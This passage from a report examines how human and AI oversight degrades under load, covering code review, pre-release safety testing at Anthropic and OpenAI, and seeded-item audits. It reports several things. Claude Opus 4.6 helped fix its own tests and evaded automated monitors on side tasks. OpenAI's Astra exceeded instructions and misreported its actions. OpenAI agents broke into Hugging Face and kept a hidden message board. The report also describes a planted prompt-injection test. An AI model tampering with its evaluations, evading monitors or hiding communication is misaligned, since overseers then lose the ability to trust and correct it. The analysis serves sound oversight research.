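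Like baggage screeners and pharmacists, people who check AI output have limited attention, and their delays are easier to see than the errors they miss. One developer told Newman and colleagues that an AI-written change fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after adding the change to the codebase.

The tendency to miss rare problems is more relevant to agent approvals than to ordinary code review. If harmful actions are as rare as weapons in baggage, approvers will probably miss a larger share of them than if they were common. Faults in code are more common, and Reviewsaur found that reviewers formally requested changes to about 1 in 23 merged pull requests. Reviewers therefore get regular practice at objecting, although a serious security flaw may still be rare enough that they don't expect it. AI-written code can also look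 better than it is. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51 percent of developers said they had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

Reviewers can also no longer rely on an author's record to decide how closely to check a change. They used to give less scrutiny to changes from colleagues with a good record, much as border staff gave less to passengers they considered low-risk. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that every change now needed the scrutiny he would give an intern's work, because he couldn't tell how much of a change its author had thought through.

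The volume of AI output is growing much faster than the workload at the border or in a pharmacy. If code per developer triples, a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would have to read 600. The hospital transporters in Kc and Terwiesch's study sped up only slightly when they were busier, and even a much larger increase in speed would not keep up with that growth. Agents can also work through the night, so reviewers may lose the quiet periods that would help them return to the full standard of review. But an organisation can pause an agent without leaving passengers stuck in a hall or patients without medicine. It can also turn work away, as the open-source project Apache DataFusion has done by limiting submissions.

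Human errors vary from person to person, but copies of the same AI model can all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 changes each contain an error, and reviewers catch 80 percent of errors on average. If the errors are unrelated, about 200 will get through. If they are all the same error and reviewers don't recognise it, all 1,000 may get through. But once somebody recognises it, reviewers can search for the other copies and fix them together, which they couldn't do with 1,000 unrelated errors.

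It is unclear how common such repetition is. The developers Newman and colleagues interviewed complained that AI tools kept making mistakes that reviewers had already corrected. In the survey, however, 32 percent of respondents said they saw the same kinds of mistakes less often than before AI-assisted coding, while 24 percent said they saw them more often. Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, so they may have seen more repetition than the typical developer.

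None of the earlier cases had a real equivalent of an AI reviewer, which can read thousands of changes without getting tired. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested how well such reviewers find bugs and concluded that they catch many that people would miss but are not ready to replace human reviewers. Superficial cues, such as statements in code comments, can mislead AI reviewers. A model that reviews its own code may also overlook errors it made when writing it. Its approval would then add little, like most of the second signatures in the children's hospital.

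GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, now lets its AI reviewer approve pull requests, according to a company notice cited in *Who Approved This?* (2026). An organisation that counts approvals without recording whether a person or a model gave them could report that every change was reviewed even after people had stopped reading the code.

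## Safety testing when AI developers race to release

AI developers also use AI to help test new models before release. Any fault the testers miss reaches everyone who uses the model. Much of the throughput pressure comes from competitors. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes developers racing to release models before one another and before increasingly capable Chinese rivals.

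### The checks before a release

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, describes the company's release process. Staff tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, including some without the usual safety training. As a precaution, they considered the scores of every snapshot, not only the final one. Specialist teams, including those for biology and cybersecurity, wrote a report of their findings, which a separate team criticised. Anthropic also consulted outside experts. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy then decided which safeguards the model needed.

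OpenAI's process is similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff report on a model's dangerous abilities and on the safeguards against them. An internal advisory group reviews both reports and recommends whether to release the model, and the company's leaders decide.

A fixed launch date can shorten every one of these checks.

| Check | What a deadline can remove |
|---|---|
| Internal tests | Some snapshots, repeated runs, and the follow-up of odd results |
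| Critical review | Time to rerun a test instead of only reading the report on it |
| Outside testing | Any experiment that takes longer than the days left |
| Final decision | The chance to ask for more evidence and still launch on time |

Cutting the number of test runs matters most for rare behaviour. By the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 children at the border, testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 1,000 if they do 3,000 runs, but only a 39 percent chance if they do 500. Testers who saw nothing could truthfully report "no instances found" in either case, so readers also need to know the number of runs. Developers can make up for some lost days by running automated tests on more computers at once, but it is harder to speed up the people who work out what caused a strange result.

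Outside testers are especially exposed to delays because they usually can't start until the model is nearly finished. If training overruns and the launch date stays the same, they have less time to test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Opus 4.6 and found that the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because learning more would have required further lengthy experiments, and Anthropic released the model without one.

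Developers also need a rule for questions still open when time runs out. In the baggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, an image that nobody had judged in time counted as harmless. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI has done the opposite, treating models as having crossed a danger threshold when staff could not rule it out.

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next thresholds, though it wrote that ruling them out with confidence was getting harder. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the test scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out, so the decision rested mainly on staff impressions. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could fully replace such a researcher, although some thought it might with better supporting software.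 As a precaution, Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model and published it on 10 February, after the launch.

### Claude helps repair its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in the same system card, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", that its testing increasingly relies on its own models. Staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure".

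Evaluation infrastructure is the software that runs and scores tests. In a test of hacking skill, for example, it might set up a target computer, record the model's commands and mark the attempt as a success or failure. A fault in any of these steps can produce a wrong score.

Anthropic itself raised the danger that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could tamper with the software used to measure it. The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. But it warned that if schedules stay tight as models improve, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It said it was monitoring the risk and developing countermeasures, but gave no details of them there.

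Anthropic itself disclosed that hurried staff handed part of a safety check to the model under test. It warned that teams may in future approve changes they don't understand, but didn't admit that anyone had already done so. The disclosure doesn't include how many changes the model made to the test software or how many of them a person read, so outsiders can't judge how much this weakened the checks. If Anthropic published both figures with every system card, readers could see whether the practice was growing.

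Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, credited Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would, but objected that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, quotes Wildeford. In it, Mowshowitz complained that Claude models had done most of the evaluating with little human supervision. He also thought outside testers, who got only days, had too little time. Even so, he expected he would have been comfortable with the release if the testing had been done properly.

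### How well Anthropic's reasons hold up

Finding no evidence of dangerous goals is reassuring only if the tests would have revealed them, and the model had helped repair the tests. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of having such goals before testing, and sound tests would detect 80 percent of models that have them and never flag a harmless one. A clean result would then lower the chance to about 0.2 percent. If a model with dangerous goals could spoil the tests half the time, a clean result would lower it only to about 0.6 percent. If it could always spoil them, the chance would stay at 1 percent, and the case for the model's safety would depend entirely on Anthropic's confidence in its training methods. That confidence is presumably based partly on tests of earlier models, and those tests may have had similar weaknesses.

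Opus 4.6 could not have compromised all of the safety testing by itself, though. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested it, employees reported on using it, and researchers examined its internal workings. A model with dangerous goals would have had to deceive all of them and also change the test software without any engineer noticing. That is difficult, but perhaps less so than it used to be, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

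Anthropic's conclusion that deliberate tampering was unlikely therefore seems reasonable, but its reasons don't address ordinary mistakes. A model with no bad intentions can still break a scoring program, and a hurried team may not notice if the broken program makes the model look safe. Engineers will probably investigate a test that crashes, but they have less reason to investigate one in which the model fails to build a weapon, because they hoped for that result.

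Anthropic caught some scoring errors only after the release. In February and March 2026, it ran better software for detecting cheating on two benchmarks, one of expert knowledge and one of web research. It found 17 cases that the original software had missed and lowered three published scores by between 0.1 and 0.24 percentage points. These benchmarks tested general ability, and Anthropic did not blame haste for the errors. An error this small could matter more in a test for dangerous abilities, especially when a model's score is close to a threshold.

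### From six months to a few days

OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for assessments that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

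OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in the same month. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the new version combined automated tests with more detailed reviews. The automated tests were meant to keep pace with more frequent model updates.

Fewer days of testing don't necessarily mean a weaker check. A computer can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team weeks by hand, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. When Anthropic assessed the later Claude Opus 4.8, for example, it could compare the model with a more capable one it had already built. The press reports also relied largely on unnamed insiders, and they described lost time without measuring what testers missed as a result. The account of the GPT-4 tester is the most worrying, because automated tests mainly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. People may find others by exploring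 a model freely, but that takes time.

US government involvement also delayed a model release in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to the trade publication teiss. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a limited group at the government's request. The general release followed in July, weeks later than planned, as Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing his customers.

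The 30 days are a maximum, and developers don't have to take part. Extra weeks help only if testers have the model during that time and can act on what they find. An arrangement OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, may help more. It brings in four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, to assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure workplace on site. If they can start while a model is still in training, a late change to the schedule will disrupt their work less.

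### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework, updated in 2025, also allows it to respond to competitors' releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder describes a narrower permission, under which OpenAI could adjust its requirements after a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not increase. OpenAI also promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

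With those conditions, the clause comes close to a declared relaxation, though it has no time limit. Its weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum standard. If a rival released a dangerous model with no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be stricter than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is available, a second can seem to add little risk. Brodie Clark used similar reasoning at the UK border when he treated the fingerprint check as one of nine checks.

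OpenAI was still using this framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability. It had already said it would revise the framework. The separate Frontier Governance Framework, which supplements the older one, contains a firmer rule, under which OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has reduced that risk. In late September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was also preparing rules that would require structured safety documentation before any large training run continued.

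Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. In February 2026, the month it released Opus 4.6, it rolled back that commitment in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argues in the new text that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

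A careful developer that stops may lose both its influence over the field and the money it spends on safety research. But every developer can make this argument, and each is likely to think itself more careful than its rivals. An unconditional promise also helps an employee who wants to halt a training run, because they can point to it without first having to win an argument about what competitors will do.

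Anthropic made this change publicly, so it was not a silent weakening, but it did leave the company freer to continue. That August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI announced a pause.

### The halts and delays of 2026

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it was pausing internal work on the model unless that work met stricter security requirements, and that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model.

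Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If an alert points to a serious security breach and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

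On 28 September, OpenAI also called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

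The cancellation is good evidence that safety tests can still stop a launch when the date is close. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back while its competitors raced ahead, because industry leaders, including Altman, had been calling for a slower pace that month. It also provides little evidence about faults that testers miss in the models OpenAI does release.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez welcomed the halt but said such decisions should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found the debate odd because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

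The incident that preceded these pauses occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI attributes it to gaps in monitoring, which it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not applied to every run in which models used tools. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Haste may have contributed to the gaps, but so may the cost of monitoring or a misjudgement about which runs were dangerous.

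California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. That allegation doesn't establish that OpenAI cut its testing short to release a model sooner, because a company can leave out a safeguard even when it has plenty of time.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had slowed down too, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued.

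The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Even if that is right, the six weeks could help the people who check Anthropic's models, provided the company doesn't make up the lost time by shortening the tests at the end. Amodei also announced an experiment that protects some of their time, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

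## Detecting that oversight has weakened

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they use it to check. A count of completed checks can't show whether they do, because it counts a hurried check the same as a careful one. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager may consider one candidate's score, profile and answers, then reject another with a click because of a low automated score, and both count as decisions by a person.

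Asking reviewers how carefully they work doesn't help much either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faults with no visible sign. People who missed these faults were often highly confident. In a smaller earlier study, users realised only afterwards that they had accepted plausible work without checking it thoroughly.

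### How airports plant threats

Airports have long measured detection directly with seeded test items, using threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) studied this technology at a European airport that used two libraries of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats.

The software picks a threat image at random and inserts it at a random place in the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. At this airport it did so for 2.9 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it planted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image; otherwise the bag goes for a further search. A screener who misses a planted threat gets a message about it. The system stores each hit or miss under the screener's login, and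 airports often calculate hit rates every six months. EU rules prescribe extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores.

Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect real detection by comparing them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found 79 percent of the items. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. But screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items, so a score of 90 percent doesn't mean a screener would catch 90 percent of real threats.

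Some planted images are easy to spot because they look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. The average hit rate at the airport rose over four years, and the researchers couldn't tell how much came from better detection rather than familiarity with the image library.

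Hit rates also need to be read alongside false alarm rates, because a screener who stops every bag catches every planted threat. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that some cabin-baggage screeners never raised an alarm on bags without a planted threat, while one did so on 19 percent of them. A few of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items. The checked-baggage system in the same study avoided this ambiguity by also planting items known to be harmless.

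### Too few items to judge one person

Hofer and Schwaninger tested whether the scores were consistent by comparing each screener's hit rate on odd and even days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. Most caught nearly all the planted threats, so chance accounted for much of the difference between their scores. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, who saw harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

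Buser and colleagues later calculated how many planted images each screener must see for a cabin-baggage score to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but a score that affects someone's job should reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. In the first six months studied, reaching 0.7 required 93 images per screener. In the last six months, it required 189, because hit rates had risen and screeners differed less. Reaching 0.9 would then have required 728 images, more than any screener saw in six months.

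A code reviewer who gets two planted faults a week would take almost a year to see even 93 of them. Replacing the easiest faults with harder ones would help, because a test that nearly everybody passes can't distinguish good reviewers from excellent ones.

### How many items reveal a fall

It takes fewer items to notice that a whole team's catch rate has fallen. Suppose a team normally catches 95 percent of seeded items, and its managers want to know if the rate drops to 85 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false warning and want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real drop. The usual approximation for the number of items is:

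*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.95 − 0.85)]² ≈ 44

The figure 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real decline. The managers would investigate after five or more misses in 44 items. A team still catching 95 percent would reach five misses about 7 percent of the time, and a team catching 85 percent about 81 percent of the time.

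This calculation treats the normal rate of 95 percent as known. Comparing peak hours with quiet ones takes far more items because both rates are uncertain.

| Fall in catch rate | Items needed if the normal rate is known | Items needed to compare peak with quiet hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 75% | 14 | 39 in each |
| 95% to 85% | 44 | 111 in each |
| 95% to 90% | 150 | 343 in each |

A team that plants one item a day will have 44 in about nine weeks. If a fifth of its items fall in peak hours, only about nine of those 44 will be peak-hour items, and the team would need more than two years to collect 111 of them. A monthly catch rate can therefore look good while the peak-hour rate is poor.

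Planting a larger share of items at peaks would shorten the wait but make the peak-hour test easier, since people are better at finding things they see often. Planting the same higher share in both periods is safer, with items assigned to peak or quiet hours at random so that the two sets are equally hard. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. If one inattentive reviewer gets most of the items, the results reflect that reviewer more than the team.

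### Seeded tests of people overseeing AI

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people approving its coding agent's actions would refuse a dangerous one. While working on coding tasks, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission prompt whose text had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

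The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They had less to lose in a test environment than a developer with a real database, so the result may understate how careful people are with their own systems. Anthropic also published the figures to support letting the classifier replace most prompts. Still, the testers caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them. Each person saw only one planted command, so the study can estimate the group's catch rate but can't identify which testers were careful.

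Players of a browser game did much better. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer analysed 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands and found that players missed about a third of the threats. But the players knew to look for threats, which made up 34 percent of the commands. An organisation that planted faults that often would overestimate how many its reviewers normally catch. The game also shows why false alarms matter. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

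Inside AI companies, such tests have so far focused on the AI monitors that read agents' activity and flag anything suspicious. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Apollo Research, their employer, has planted failures in agents' records to measure how many Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss. They know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50.

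Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout all agent activity and measuring the share that gets past both monitors and people. That share would include flaws that no person ever saw, which a test of the reviewers alone would leave out. They warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate everyday detection.

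### Review time and rejection rate

Review times and rejections are easier to monitor, because many organisations already log them. Both are more useful when plotted against load, such as items per reviewer per hour. If reviewers spend less time on each item and reject fewer whenever load rises, they may be checking less.

Reviewers who speed up may still be checking just as well. In the airport field study that Buser describes, screeners sped up during a session without catching fewer threats, except when load was high. Better tools can also shorten reviews. In a study described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

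Many logs don't record review time, only the time between an item's arrival and the decision. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the median wait grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Over the same period, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and reviewers wrote fewer comments, so the extra hours were probably mostly time in the queue rather than more careful reading. To measure review time, software has to record when the reviewer opens and closes each item, though an item can be open without anyone reading it.

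Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were approving out of habit. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. But the study did not measure the quality of the AI-written code. If it had improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

A 99 percent approval rate may mean that the requests were good or that the reviewer wasn't paying attention. Comparing approval rates for different kinds of request gives a hint about which. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts but rejecting 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. These users evidently do object to some things, though they may reject a plan as a matter of taste. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) summarises the UK regulator's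 advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

### A second, unhurried reading

Somebody has to check approved items again to tell whether the system is good or reviewers have stopped reading. An organisation can draw a random sample, mostly from peak hours, when misses are most likely, with some from quiet hours for comparison. A qualified person then reads each item for as long as it needs, without knowing who approved it or when. This person will find little wrong in either group if the system is good, but will find bad items, especially from peak hours, if reviewers have stopped reading.

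*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a related test. An organisation takes enough time and resources to establish the right decisions on past cases, then puts those cases back into the approval stream. Differences between the reviewers' decisions and the right ones indicate what reviewers miss under normal load.

Because the sample comes mainly from peaks, its error rate overstates the rate for the whole month unless analysts weight the two groups by their true sizes. A second reader can also miss the same errors as the first, particularly if both rely on the same AI summary. Re-reading a sample can't replace the original check. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, the ICO's draft guidance says human involvement must be meaningful in every decision about a person, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough.

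### Records, inspections and covert tests

All the measures so far cover items that reached a reviewer, but some items never do. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The actions that follow leave no gap in the approval log, because nobody was asked to approve them, but they should appear in a separate log of what the agent did. Comparing logs kept by different people or systems can therefore reveal a skipped check, much as the port's own log at Calais contained suspensions missing from headquarters' list. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as an agent retrying one approved action three times. Logs copied from the same source will agree even when both are wrong.

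An unannounced inspector can see things that no log contains, such as a reviewer approving requests under a colleague's login. John Vine discovered the fingerprint suspensions at Heathrow during an inspection. Bad findings from an inspection are stronger evidence than good ones, because people tend to be more careful while someone is watching and a visit during a quiet hour reveals little about busy periods.

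In a covert test, someone tries to get a real problem through the whole system without warning the staff. For AI-assisted decisions, the ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Planted X-ray images test only the person at the screen, whereas covert tests also cover hand searches and pat-downs. Covert tests are expensive, so each person faces few of them. The screeners Buser and colleagues studied averaged about 2.5 each over four years. The tester also needs to be independent, since US screeners did worse on tests run by a contractor than on tests run by local staff.

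Covert tests can also measure how quickly staff act. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. A record of reviews alone would have made the response look fast, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### A release week with 800 requests a day

Suppose a software team has agents that ask permission for 400 actions a day, such as changing a database or sending files outside the company. Its reviewers have 16 hours a day between them, and the written standard is two minutes per request, so they can review 480 requests a day. In the third of five weeks, the team prepares a release, and requests double to 800 a day. To keep up, the reviewers can spend at most 72 seconds on each.

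Three percent of the requests are test items planted by a security colleague outside the team. The software prevents these items from running even if they are approved. All the numbers here are invented.

| Measure | Two weeks before | Release week | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 4,000 of 4,000 | 4,000 of 4,000 | 4,000 of 4,000 |
| Average review time | 115 seconds | 70 seconds | 90 seconds |
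| Real requests refused | 116 of 3,880 (3%) | 58 of 3,880 (1.5%) | 97 of 3,880 (2.5%) |
| Seeded items caught | 114 of 120 (95%) | 102 of 120 (85%) | 108 of 120 (90%) |

The completion count was perfect throughout, but the catch rate fell by 10 percentage points in the release week. Chance alone would produce such a drop less than 1 percent of the time.

Refusals of real requests also halved, perhaps because the agents made fewer bad requests that week. If they made as many as usual, the 3,822 approved requests include about 58 that reviewers would normally have refused. A random sample of 300 approvals would then contain four or five of them, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 percent. The security colleague spends 25 hours re-reading 300 approvals from the release week, at five minutes each, and finds five that reviewers should have refused. Another 100 from the quiet weeks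 contain none.

Five bad approvals in a sample of 300 suggest about 64 in the whole week, though anything from about 20 to 150 is plausible. Even if there were only 20, the reviewers caught at most three-quarters of the real bad requests, compared with 85 percent of the seeded ones. The seeded items were too easy, and the colleague needs to write subtler ones.

The agents' own activity log for that week lists 4,290 actions of the kinds that need approval, 468 more than the reviewers approved. On Tuesday, someone had clicked "don't ask again". Neither the seeded items nor the re-reading could have revealed the extra actions, because they never reached a reviewer. An auditor who arrives unannounced on Thursday sees two reviewers deciding from one-line summaries without opening the full command.

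The colleague also runs a covert test by planting an instruction in a customer's message that leads an agent to request an export of dummy customer records. One reviewer refuses, but nobody pauses the agent. Forty minutes later, the agent sends a reworded request to another reviewer, who approves it. In the logs, this looks like one correct refusal and one ordinary approval.

After the release, requests return to 400 a day, but reviewers still spend only 90 seconds on each, which looks like drift. The 90 percent catch rate isn't enough to confirm this, since chance would produce a gap that size from the old rate about one time in ten. For a proper comparison, the team would need 343 seeded items, which would take nearly six weeks to collect at 12 a day, as well as more items from before the release.

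### Gaming and surveillance

Any of these measures can stop working once it becomes a target. Reviewers who must meet a minimum review time can leave a window open while they do something else. A quota for refusals encourages them to refuse harmless requests, and a bonus for catching seeded items encourages them to learn what those items look like or to warn one another. Managers can also cheat by planting easy items and reporting the high catch rate that results.

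Using several measures together makes them harder to game. A reviewer who refuses everything will catch all the seeded items but raise more false alarms. Leaving windows open produces long review times, but a second reader will still find the bad items the reviewer approved. It also helps if someone outside the team writes the seeded items and replaces them often. Reviewers may still game a measure that determines their pay, so an organisation will learn more if it uses the results to decide how much work a team can handle rather than to set pay.

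The surveillance objection is harder to answer. Software that times every decision can be used to discipline people, or to make them work faster, as the on-screen timer at CVS allegedly was. The ICO warns in *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools* that fully automated decisions about workers could pose risks to their rights and freedoms.

Much of the monitoring can be done without judging individuals. An organisation needs results by hour and by team to find out whether peaks weaken a check, and most reviewers see too few seeded items for a fair personal score. It can tell staff that it plants items without saying which ones, as the airport did. Team averages can hide one person who approves everything, though, and at airports the differences between screeners were much larger than the effect of load. If an organisation examines individual results, it should wait until it has enough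 items, and a manager should talk to the reviewer before drawing conclusions, because someone with a poor score may have worked all the busiest shifts.

There is still little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

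## Keeping checks intact at peak demand

An organisation whose checks weaken at busy times can cut the number of incoming items or add reviewers. If it can't do either in time, it can openly permit a lighter check instead of leaving each reviewer to hurry.

### Limiting what comes in

Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, to Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts submitting their first change each month had more than tripled since June, and one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb (2026), one of the maintainers, thinks most of the new submissions came from short prompts to AI agents, with little or no human review. His *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* describes how the maintainers responded.

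Outside contributors may now have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts. The project declines submissions from agents that work without meaningful human oversight. Maintainers also close pull requests much sooner when authors ignore review comments or reply with unedited AI output. They use a script to help find the most prolific accounts.

The cap ties each author's pace to the reviewers' pace, because an author at the cap can open a new pull request only after an old one is merged or closed. But it doesn't limit the number of authors, so two hundred newcomers could still have 600 pull requests open between them. On 1 December, Lamb wrote that the backlog was still climbing. The new rules may have slowed its growth, but they had not brought the work within the reviewers' capacity.

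Some of the burden falls on careful newcomers, who may have to hold back a good fourth idea. Lamb used to believe the project owed a review to anyone who had taken the trouble to contribute, and he found it demotivating to give that up. A company that runs its own agents has an easier choice, because capping the number of requests each agent has waiting hurts only the people who need that agent's work.

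### Making authors do more of the work

DataFusion also moved some of the checking to the people who submit code. It used to run automatic tests of every change on shared computers, but on some days in the autumn tests took more than seven hours to start. Contributors now run the tests on their own GitHub allowance, and tests in the main project finish within minutes again.

Lamb also asks authors to explain their changes in their own words. After a few rounds of this, one author's pull request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and it became clearer what the change did. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need six hours for the first version of that change and less than one hour for the last.

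Lamb chose these examples, and the rounds of comments also took reviewers' time. The saving is larger if authors do this work before anyone else looks at the change. But it can't replace the review, because an author who has misunderstood the problem may clearly explain the wrong solution.

### Staffing for the peak

The software team in the earlier example received 400 requests a day in four ordinary weeks and 800 a day in a release week. That averages 480 a day, the most its reviewers could check at two minutes each. In the release week the team was 53 reviewer-hours short, which a manager who looked only at the average would miss.

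If the company hired enough permanent reviewers to cover the release week, half their time would be free in the other four weeks. Borrowing trained reviewers from other teams for the release week would be cheaper. Borrowed reviewers do need the training, as the Border Force found with its temporary staff at Birmingham. Permanent staff can use the quiet weeks to re-read past approvals and write seeded test items.

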